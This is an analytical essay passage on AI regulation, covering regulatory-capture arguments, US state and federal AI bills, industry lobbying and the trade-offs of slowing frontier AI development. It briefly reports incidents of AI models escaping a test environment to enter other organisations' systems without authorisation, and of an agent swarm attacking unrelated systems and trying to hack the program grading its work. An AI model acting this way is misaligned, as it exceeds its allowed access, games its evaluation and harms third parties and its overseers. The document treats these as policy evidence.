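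Kulveit does not think anyone had to design the idea for this purpose. In his account, people recombine old ideas, and the combinations that relieve the most discomfort spread furthest. The ingredients here include disgust at human cruelty, the fight against racism, love of one's children and the belief that history has a direction. He expects the idea to appeal most to people who work closest to advanced AI. The company staff at Faggella's symposium fit that prediction, though they may also have gone because they know more than most people about what AI can do.

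None of this shows that successionism is false. A woman might believe that smoking causes cancer only because she hated her father's pipe, and she would still be right. Kulveit's side could be explained the same way, since people who dread being replaced have an obvious motive to believe that humans are irreplaceable. Kulveit does call successionism false and dangerous, but he gives his reasons separately, in an appendix.

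His account matters more when someone treats the idea's popularity as evidence for it. If 50 AI researchers would have found successionism comforting whether or not it was true, learning that all 50 believe it should hardly change anyone's mind. The strength of Shiller's argument, by contrast, doesn't depend on how many people believe it.

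## Safety rules as protection for large companies

Many accelerationists attribute the push for safety rules to the money the rules would make for companies that already lead the market, much as Kulveit attributes successionism to the comfort it gives people who build AI. These accelerationists are alleging regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it governs, often by keeping out their competitors.

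### Stigler, Yandle and Andreessen

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in a 1971 article, "The Theory of Economic Regulation". He argued that industries usually seek regulation and benefit from it, because a government can do things for companies that they can't do themselves, such as forbid new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

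Stigler also explained why voters put up with this. Suppose a rule lets each of five airlines earn an extra $20 million a year, and costs 100 million passengers $2 each. The public loses $200 million and the airlines gain only $100 million. But each airline can spend millions on lobbying and still profit, while a passenger who spends an afternoon writing to her senator stands to save only $2.

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described the alliances behind such rules, using bans on Sunday alcohol sales as an example. Baptists support a ban because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. A politician can then take money from the bootleggers while defending the ban on moral grounds, as the Baptists do.

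In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June, Andreessen (2023) applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory of regulation to AI. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI may destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive.

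Andreessen had some grounds for suspicion. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI models. Andreessen was less fair in also suspecting academics and campaigners whose employers pay them to warn about AI. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of the links behind this accusation and found Stanford researchers who had listed many benefits of AI as well as some dangers.

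Andreessen's main evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger. JPMorgan Chase, the largest, grew by roughly 70%, from about $2.2 trillion in assets at the end of 2008 to about $3.7 trillion at the end of 2022. But the American economy grew by about 75% over the same period, before adjusting for inflation, so the bank did not grow relative to the economy. Regulators also made the largest banks hold more capital, although the banks lobbied against it.

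Small banks support his argument better. Very few new ones opened in the decade after the law passed, and even a bank with one branch has to pay someone to read the rules. Interest rates near zero also made banking less profitable, so the law is probably only part of the explanation.

### Three claims

People who make the capture argument about AI often run together three claims:

1. Some companies want safety rules because they would profit from them.
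2. The rules would in fact shut out competitors.
3. The risks are therefore exaggerated.

A company's private emails could prove the first claim, about motives, but not the second, about the rule's effects, because executives can be wrong about what a rule will do. The second claim could also be true even if everyone who supported the rule had the best intentions. The third claim is about what AI systems can do, and the other two have little bearing on it.

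The chemical company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In 1986 it announced its support for international limits. It was working on substitutes at the time, so a ban was likely to help it and hurt manufacturers that had none. Even if DuPont cared only about this advantage and got everything it wanted, the ozone layer over Antarctica was still thinning, as scientists outside the refrigerant business had measured.

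A company's financial interest makes its warnings weaker evidence, so it is sensible to set aside what its executives say about the danger, whether alarming or reassuring, and look at evidence that does not depend on their word. Some such evidence exists. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, after reaching the internet from a test environment. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. The organisations whose systems the models entered can presumably check what happened, though these cases fall far short of proving that AI could kill everyone.

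Andreessen accepts that attacking people's motives is not enough and that their arguments should be answered on the merits. A few paragraphs later he questions their motives again, though he says he would not normally do so.

### Who wanted SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, is a good test of the first two claims because companies had to take a position on specific legislation. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

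Someone who fine-tuned (further trained) a covered model would have become responsible for the result only after spending more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. A start-up that spent $2 million would have had none of these duties, and the original developer would have remained responsible.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, which suggests that they did not see it as a way to exclude rivals. Andreessen's firm and Y Combinator also opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk, although it would have covered his company xAI. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

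This is strong evidence against the first claim as an account of SB 1047, but a company may want one kind of rule and fight another. OpenAI could have favoured a federal licence while objecting to the risk of lawsuits in California. Its lobbying record suggests that it wanted little regulation of either kind. Documents that *Time* obtained in June 2023 showed the company had pressed European officials to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In May 2025 he told the Senate that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

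The opponents had a better argument about the second claim. Meta would have remained responsible for what other people did with a covered model after making modest changes to it, and might have kept its weights private as a result. A start-up that the bill did not regulate could then have lost the free model it used to build its product. An exemption for small companies does not prevent this, because the burden reaches them through their supplier.

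Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Critics had made the opposite complaint, that the bill would crush small developers. Both worries are reasonable, and moving the threshold to ease one makes the other worse.

### SB 53 and RAISE

A year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state and may not punish employees who raise concerns. The law does not require an outside audit, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

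New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, is similar to California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California generally allows 15 days, and repeated violations can cost up to $3 million.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The company arguably had little to lose, since it already published a safety policy. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei mentioned in 2025 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published them too. The law therefore put the most pressure on large companies with weaker policies, while a new competitor with $50 million in revenue would be exempt from its main duties.

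Under the revenue test, however, a laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no product to sell could train one of the world's most capable models and still count as small. Fixed fines also fall more heavily on smaller companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 0.002% for one that takes in $50 billion.

### One federal law or many state laws

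Much of the lobbying since then has been about pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal AI law must replace state laws because rules that differ from state to state are costly and confusing.

A patchwork of state laws can favour large companies. If complying with each state's law costs $200,000 a year in legal work, 20 different laws cost $4 million. That would be a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million, and one five-thousandth of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion. This argument is strong when applied to laws that cover, for example, everyone who uses AI to screen job applicants, but weak when applied to SB 53 and RAISE, which were written to spare companies as small as that start-up.

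What replaces the state laws also matters. In 2025 a Senate draft would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years without creating a federal standard. Amodei opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His administration later proposed that Congress pre-empt state laws without setting up a new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

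OpenAI published a framework for federal regulation in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework described the pre-emption of state laws in far more detail than how to measure risks, set thresholds or find qualified assessors. If Congress passed only the finished parts, companies would be freed from state laws immediately, before the federal rules were ready.

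### Anthropic's two proposals

Accelerationists accuse Anthropic more often than any other company of wanting regulation for profit. In June 2026, Anthropic said Congress should pre-empt state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In October, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, and people who work on AI safety were furious.

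Hashim writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden SB 53, RAISE and a similar law in Illinois, and would have given the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. AI companies could also pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition would do little to keep an evaluator independent if it hoped to be hired again the next year.

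Hashim liked parts of the draft, including its rules on company security and on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic told reporters that the bill set out policies the company had supported since June. After the criticism, Anthropic said the wording on pre-emption was imprecise and promised to revise it.

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a sequel to his September call for the industry to slow down. It proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole frontier. It goes well beyond the draft on several points.

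| | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies, or evaluators they license |
| When the government can block a model | When a court agrees that it poses an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | When it presents an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined administrative process |
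| What the government can block | Release or use | Release, internal use and training |
| State laws on frontier AI | Mostly overridden | Mostly free to go further than federal law |

Some of the details come from *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and again before selling it. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Companies might also have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later models, and Anthropic says it already waits 14 days. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment.

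The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most from these rules. The answer differs from rule to rule. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, observes that the power to block training, combined with limits on capability, comes close to a licence to train. Stigler would expect an established company to want such a licence. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation. Both would hurt the Chinese laboratories whose cheaper models compete with Anthropic's.

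The waiting period, by contrast, would burden leading companies more than those behind them. A company that trained four new frontier models a year and waited 14 days after each would spend 56 days unable to use its best model for research. A competitor three months behind might not have to wait at all, because its models would be no more capable than ones already in use. Amodei also says that following the rules should not protect a company from being sued, which suggests that he is not trying to write a law in his own favour.

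### The Accord

The six companies in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have promised much less. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", however capable it is.

Mascellino describes four layers of oversight. A company should monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An external auditor should then examine both, and an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports. The Accord created no legal duties, although it acknowledges that some of these measures might eventually become law. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves.

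On 3 December the companies agreed on the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The companies set no date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had examined a model.

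The Accord places no burden on small developers today, since none of them signed it, but standards that follow it might. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the government may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. If the six signatories wrote those standards and government departments later refused to buy from anyone who failed to meet them, the largest companies would decide what their smaller rivals had to do to get a government contract. Someone who worries about regulatory capture should find this possibility more alarming than SB 53.

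### Duties that weigh more on small developers

Most safety work has a fixed cost, so it takes a larger share of a small developer's budget, as does the legal work of complying with differing state laws. Suppose writing a risk plan, hiring an auditor and answering the auditor's questions cost any company $4 million a year. With SB 53's exemption for companies under $500 million in revenue, a small developer would pay nothing, and a company just above the threshold would pay 0.8% of its revenue. A well-chosen threshold can therefore remove most of the disadvantage, but for a small company that had to meet them, some duties would cost more than others.

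| Duty | Who finds it harder |
|---|---|
| Publishing a risk plan | Small developers, though they can adapt one that a larger company has published |
| Outside audits and embedded evaluators | Small developers, unless the fee depends on size |
| A separate safety team and an independent board committee | Small developers; a company of twelve people has nobody to spare |
| Protecting the weights from theft by a foreign state | Small developers, because good security is expensive at any size |
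| Waiting for test results | Small developers may run out of money; large ones lose more sales |
| Limits on the most capable models | Whoever is ahead, which usually means a large company |

A start-up with ten weeks of cash would use almost a third of it during a three-week test. A government could reduce this problem by testing small companies' models first. It could also charge large developers more for evaluation and use the money to test small developers' models for free. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration can waive the fee for a small company's first drug application.

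An article in Lawfare notes that Amodei has often said rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. This would protect most start-ups, but not a small company trying to reach the frontier, which is the competitor an established developer has most reason to fear. Exempting that company too would be hard to justify on safety grounds, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company builds it. It would be better to pay for the company's safety tests than to exempt it from them.

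### Capture by blocking rules

Stigler's reasoning about airlines applies equally to an industry that wants no rules. If a safety law would cost five AI companies $100 million each, they have a strong reason to fight it, while each of the millions of people it protects has very little reason to lobby for it. Companies can capture the government by blocking a law as well as by writing one.

Andreessen did not mention the example of Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology start-ups. Dodd-Frank applied stricter supervision to banks with more than $50 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank lobbied to raise that threshold, and in 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion. The bank collapsed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets, three months before Andreessen published his essay. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that weaker supervision had contributed to the collapse.

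Money in AI politics has mostly backed fewer state rules. Leading the Future is a group of super PACs, campaign organisations that can raise and spend unlimited sums. It started in August 2025 with large contributions from Andreessen's firm and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In January 2026 it said it had raised $125 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored RAISE and was running for Congress. Meta set aside a reported $65 million for its own political groups in the states.

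On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group's leaders include Brad Carson, the former congressman who told Faggella's symposium that AI should remain a tool. By those figures, Leading the Future had raised more than six times what Anthropic gave. A critic who calls Anthropic's money an attempt to buy regulation should be equally suspicious of the larger sum.

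The spending has not achieved everything its donors wanted. SB 53 and RAISE are law, and Democrats, who are preparing AI legislation, won both houses of Congress in November. That result is not simply a defeat for Leading the Future, which supports candidates from both parties. But the administration has so far asked the largest companies for promises in place of laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," which would suit an industry that had captured its regulator.

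Amodei wrote in an essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one careless company could put everyone at risk. The same day, Altman and Brockman published an essay that also called for limits on the most capable AI. Parekh points out that their essay gave the government no role in enforcing those limits.

### Telling capture from sincerity

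The leaked draft is useful evidence because lobbyists wrote it for legislators and did not expect the public to read it. If a company asks for strict rules in its essays and loose ones in its drafts, the drafts are the better guide to what it wants. OpenAI privately asked for weaker rules than it had called for in public when it lobbied in Europe in 2023, and Anthropic did the same in October 2026. This is a kind of regulatory capture, but the opposite of the kind Andreessen described, in which large companies seek stricter rules to protect themselves.

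A legislator could also learn a lot about why a large company supports a safety bill by proposing an amendment that adds a levy on the largest developers to pay for testing their smaller competitors' models. The levy would take a little of the company's money but leave the bill's safety benefits intact. If the company had supported the bill to get rid of competitors, it would lose its main reason for wanting the bill and would probably raise a technical objection as a pretext.

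After a law passes, researchers can count how many new developers enter the market, what customers pay and how many serious incidents occur. If new developers disappeared, prices rose and incidents continued at the same rate, regulatory capture would be the most likely explanation. If incidents fell and new companies kept appearing, it would be hard to argue that the rules served only established companies. Stigler tested his theory by comparing the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s with the strength of the railways and other interests in each state. Too few states have AI laws for a similar study yet.

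The next evidence may come from Anthropic's revised AI safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company will rewrite its draft and that the new Congress meets in January. If the new version still lets evaluators certify themselves and requires a court to decide whether to stop a dangerous model, Anthropic will be asking Congress for much less than Amodei asked for in public.

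## Whether faster progress is safer than slower progress

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His proposals for legislation followed this simpler request. Many accelerationists think that slowing AI would lead to more deaths, and some think it would also make AI more dangerous. They argue that during a delay, sick people would die whom faster progress could have saved, computing power would accumulate, developers would be unable to learn from systems in use, less careful rivals would take the lead, and the world would remain exposed to other dangers for longer.

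### The call to slow down

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now does more of the work of building the next AI. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

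Amodei would let companies keep training new models, but he wants them to take enough time to make each one safe, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Anthropic has promised to give such evaluators access whether or not anyone else does. Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the speed of progress, and their governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

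According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei's essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously. The Trump White House pushed back, and Beijing called the essay fearmongering. The Accord that the White House and six companies signed seventeen days later included some of the checking Amodei wanted, but not the slowdown.

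Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, thinks much of the worry is reasonable but mixed with "crass self-interest" and elitism. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei's wording partly supports both critics, since he promises that coordination would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would appeal to whoever is ahead. Still, a slowdown could benefit Anthropic and also prevent a disaster, as with DuPont and the ozone layer.

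### Deaths during a delay

Amodei has a personal reason to take the harm of delay seriously, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would save most of them, a slowdown that postpones its arrival will lead to more deaths.

Suppose that AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, and that only people now alive count. Then 62 million people would die during a one-year delay. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average, so the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.76 points, for example from 10% to below about 9.24%.

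That figure is sensitive to the assumptions. If AI prevented only half of deaths, the figure would fall to 0.38 points. If AI instead prevented all deaths but gave each person it saved ten more years, a year's delay would mean the loss of 620 million years of life. Extinction would mean the loss of 328 billion, because the average person would lose about 40 years.

| What AI would do, and who counts | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
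|---|---|
| End all deaths; only people now alive count | 0.76 percentage points |
| Prevent half of deaths; only people now alive count | 0.38 points |
| Give everyone it saves ten more years; only people now alive count | 0.19 points |
| Make a vast future possible; future generations count equally | 0.0000001 points |

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than settling space quickly. Bostrom accepted that every second's delay wastes room for an enormous number of happy lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and extinction would lose all of that time. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. Anyone who gives future people equal weight should therefore accept a year's delay for almost any gain in safety.

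Bostrom also noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people should put more weight on speed, because those people will otherwise die of old age. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out that view in detail and leaves future generations for later work. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will kill the patient anyway. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 years on average. Launching it immediately would therefore raise life expectancy as long as

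(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching, and few people who want a slowdown want it to last forever. Bostrom therefore adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. If p is the risk at the start, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after, the best time to wait is

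t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no time at all if that comes out negative. With a starting risk of 20%, and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the answer is about eight months. If research removes half the risk each year, it is about two and a half years. If research removes only a hundredth, there is no point in waiting, because people die in the meantime and AI hardly gets any safer.

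The shortest of these waits, eight months, depends heavily on Bostrom's simplifying assumption of a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. That rate gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but deaths cluster in old age, and only 0.76% of people will die this year. Using 0.76% in his formula gives a wait of about 11 years. That is a little too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it is much closer to the right answer than eight months.

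Bostrom's point about when to wait is more convincing. He expects safety research to go fastest once an AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using the system widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Accelerationists who quote the first half should also accept the second, which calls for a pause when competitive pressure will probably be strongest.

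Bostrom says his model does not by itself support any policy. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *optimal timing for superintelligence* expected people to quote the model in favour of acceleration anyway and forget the assumptions. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, still calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from speed than a student does.

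### Growth compared with cures

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, considers how much risk a society should accept for the sake of wealth. In its model, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should accept a risk of about 35%. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, it should accept only 4.9%.

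On the second assumption, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only about 7%, because money can improve a person's life only so much. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds that a society whose well-being levels off in this way should tolerate very little risk, however fast AI makes its economy grow.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction far more than greater wealth does. When Jones supposed that AI would also halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk rose from 4.9% to 29%. Living longer and avoiding extinction both give people more years, so a gain in life expectancy can offset a higher risk of extinction. This gives accelerationists a good reason to emphasize curing cancer rather than economic growth.

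| Model | Who counts | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | Everyone who could ever live | Sooner or more safely | A percentage point less risk is worth over 10 million years' delay |
| Bostrom, 2026 | People now alive | Now or never | Launch if the risk is below 97% |
| Bostrom, 2026 | People now alive | When to launch | Usually a wait of a few years at most |
| Jones, growth only | Present and future people, with later years counting for less | Use AI or never use it | Use it if the risk is below 4.9% |
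| Jones, longer lives too | The same | The same | Use it if the risk is below 29% |

Jones also tried giving the future more weight. In the case with longer lives and infinite wealth, this raised the acceptable risk above 90%, which seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. The risk rises because a society that refuses AI in his model refuses it permanently, so every later generation misses the cure. With a one-year delay, people would miss only one year of cures. His figures are therefore a reason not to ban AI forever, but they give much less support for opposing a delay until 2028.

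Jones himself says delay may be best if safety research can lower the risk. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), which extends Jones's model, found pauses worthwhile in some cases after a 2025 correction to its code. Amodei objects more broadly to calculations like these in his November essay. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of cosmic dice with fixed odds because he thinks the odds depend on how carefully people build it.

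### Whether a slower frontier delays medicine

All these calculations assume that slowing AI slows medicine equally. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening gives reason to doubt this. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. The trial covered about 106,000 women, and its interim results had shown that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%.

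The AI in the trial was a specialised program for reading mammograms, and the researchers began enrolling women in April 2021, more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A limit on how fast frontier models advance would not have delayed the trial. The researchers spent much of the time following the women for two years after screening to find out which cancers the radiologists had missed, and a more capable chatbot could not have shortened that period. Hospitals could have kept using the program throughout a frontier slowdown.

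One trial can't show that frontier models do nothing for medicine. Amodei hopes that AI systems able to do a biologist's research will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a slowdown could well delay those systems. But the 0.76-point figure applies in full only if every life AI could save depends on the newest models. If a tenth of those lives do, and existing or specialised systems can save the rest on schedule, a year's slowdown at the frontier needs to reduce the risk of extinction by only 0.076 points.

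### A stockpile of chips

Someone who would accept the deaths might still think that a pause would leave AI more dangerous when development resumes. During a pause, developers cannot train larger models, but factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding more efficient methods. When the pause ends, developers can use all the accumulated chips and methods at once. Bostrom lists this buildup, called the hardware overhang, among the ways a pause could backfire.

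Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run quadruples every year. Without a pause, developers use 1 unit now, 4 units in a year and 16 in two years. With a two-year pause, they stay at 1 unit and then jump to 16, skipping the 4-unit models, whose failures might have been a useful warning. In Bostrom's most extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on ordinary consumer hardware, and governments can no longer control it.

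The jump after the pause only takes developers to the 16 units they would have reached in two years anyway, and the pause gives them two more years to study the models they started with. The overhang makes the world less safe only if experience with the 4-unit models would have improved safety more than that extra time.

A government could also end the pause in stages, allowing 4 units in the first year and 16 in the second, though it would need to keep monitoring data centres as it did during the pause. A pause might also slow the stockpiling, since a company that can't train a larger model has less reason to order chips for one, though it would still need many to serve its customers. Buterin's hardware pause would leave more of the problem in place, because it turns chips off without stopping anyone from making them.

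Amodei's plan largely avoids a sudden jump because it lets models improve throughout. But unused chips could also accumulate under a speed limit, and a company that broke the limit could then leap further ahead than it can today. The overhang is therefore a good argument against a long pause that ends all at once, and a reason to make any speed limit hard to break.

### Learning from systems in use

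OpenAI has long defended releasing its models step by step, on the grounds that people find out how a system fails by using it. Millions of customers will find failures that laboratory testers didn't think of, and those failures do little harm while the models are weak.

Amodei partly agrees. He thinks the pause the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Trying to solve alignment with them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models offer almost endless insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

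That is a stronger reason to be glad that today's models exist than to build their successors quickly, because people can keep using and studying today's models during a slowdown. They would learn less about systems that don't exist yet, but would have longer to act on what they learned.

Faster progress produces more to learn from, but the lessons also go out of date sooner, because learning from an accident takes time. Suppose researchers need six months to work out why a swarm of agents went wrong and to fix the cause. If AI capability doubles every three months, the newest models will by then be four times as capable as the ones that failed. If it doubles once a year, they will be only 1.4 times as capable, and the fix is more likely to work on them.

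In the version of Bostrom's model that includes safety tests, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe also has a 20% chance of failing each test. Because it passes four times out of five, one pass is weak evidence of safety, and developers have to keep testing to get a good result. Bostrom points out that tests help only if the people in charge are willing and able to wait when a system fails. A company that expects to lose its lead within weeks may be unwilling or unable to wait.

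### Rivals who keep going

The most common objection to slowing down is probably that rivals might take the lead. This assumes that rivals won't slow down too, that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a lasting advantage, and that the company or country now ahead would be more careful with it than the one behind.

Suppose a careful company and a careless one are racing to build superintelligence. Using invented numbers, say the chance of catastrophe is 5% if the careful company wins at full speed and 20% if the careless one wins. The careful company can cut its own risk to 2% by slowing down, but this makes it more likely to lose.

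| What happens | Careful company's chance of winning | Risk if it wins | Risk if the careless company wins | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go at full speed | 80% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| The careful company slows down and has a small lead | 50% | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| The careful company slows down and has a large lead | 75% | 2% | 20% | 6.5% |
| Both slow down | 80% | 2% | 10% | 3.6% |

Slowing down alone makes a catastrophe more likely when a company has a small lead, as the objection predicts, but less likely when the lead is large, because the company can use part of its lead to work on safety and usually still win. Bostrom considers this kind of pause by the leader one of the more attractive ones, since it needs no new authority to enforce and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead amounts to a few months.

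Total risk is lowest when rivals slow down together, so the danger from rivals is also a reason to seek an agreement with them. Altman and Musk's support for Amodei's essay suggests that American companies might accept one, though voicing support didn't require them to give anything up. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and would need the government's help.

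China is the harder case. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would be useful but is a much smaller step than allowing inspections.

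Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety but keep export controls on chips. Beijing's hostile reaction to his essay is unsurprising, since he is asking a rival to slow down while trying to keep it behind. He could answer that the controls give America enough of a lead to slow down safely if no agreement is possible. On the invented figures above, he would be right, provided the lead was large and the company holding it used it to slow down.

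He would also have to be right about who is careful. Goertzel doubts that getting AGI into the right hands is the answer, because he thinks everyone has the same mixture of good and bad impulses. In his account, pressure from rivals makes people, companies and nations grandiose and self-protective. If Goertzel is right, a race will tend to make careful competitors less careful, and the 5% in the first row of the table will rise the longer they run at full speed.

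### Longer exposure to other dangers

Slowing down is also dangerous if the world is already at risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, two economists start from the idea that each level of technology carries some yearly risk of a catastrophe that would end civilisation. The chance of surviving is

survival = e^(−total risk),

where the total risk is the sum of the yearly risks. A society that develops faster spends less time at each dangerous level, so its total is smaller.

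Suppose the yearly risk is 0.2%, and in 100 years technology will be good enough to remove it. The chance of surviving until then is about 82%. If everything developed twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 50 years, and the chance of surviving it would be about 90%. If technology stopped where it is, the risk would never go away. The chance of surviving 1,000 years would be about 14%, and it would keep falling after that.

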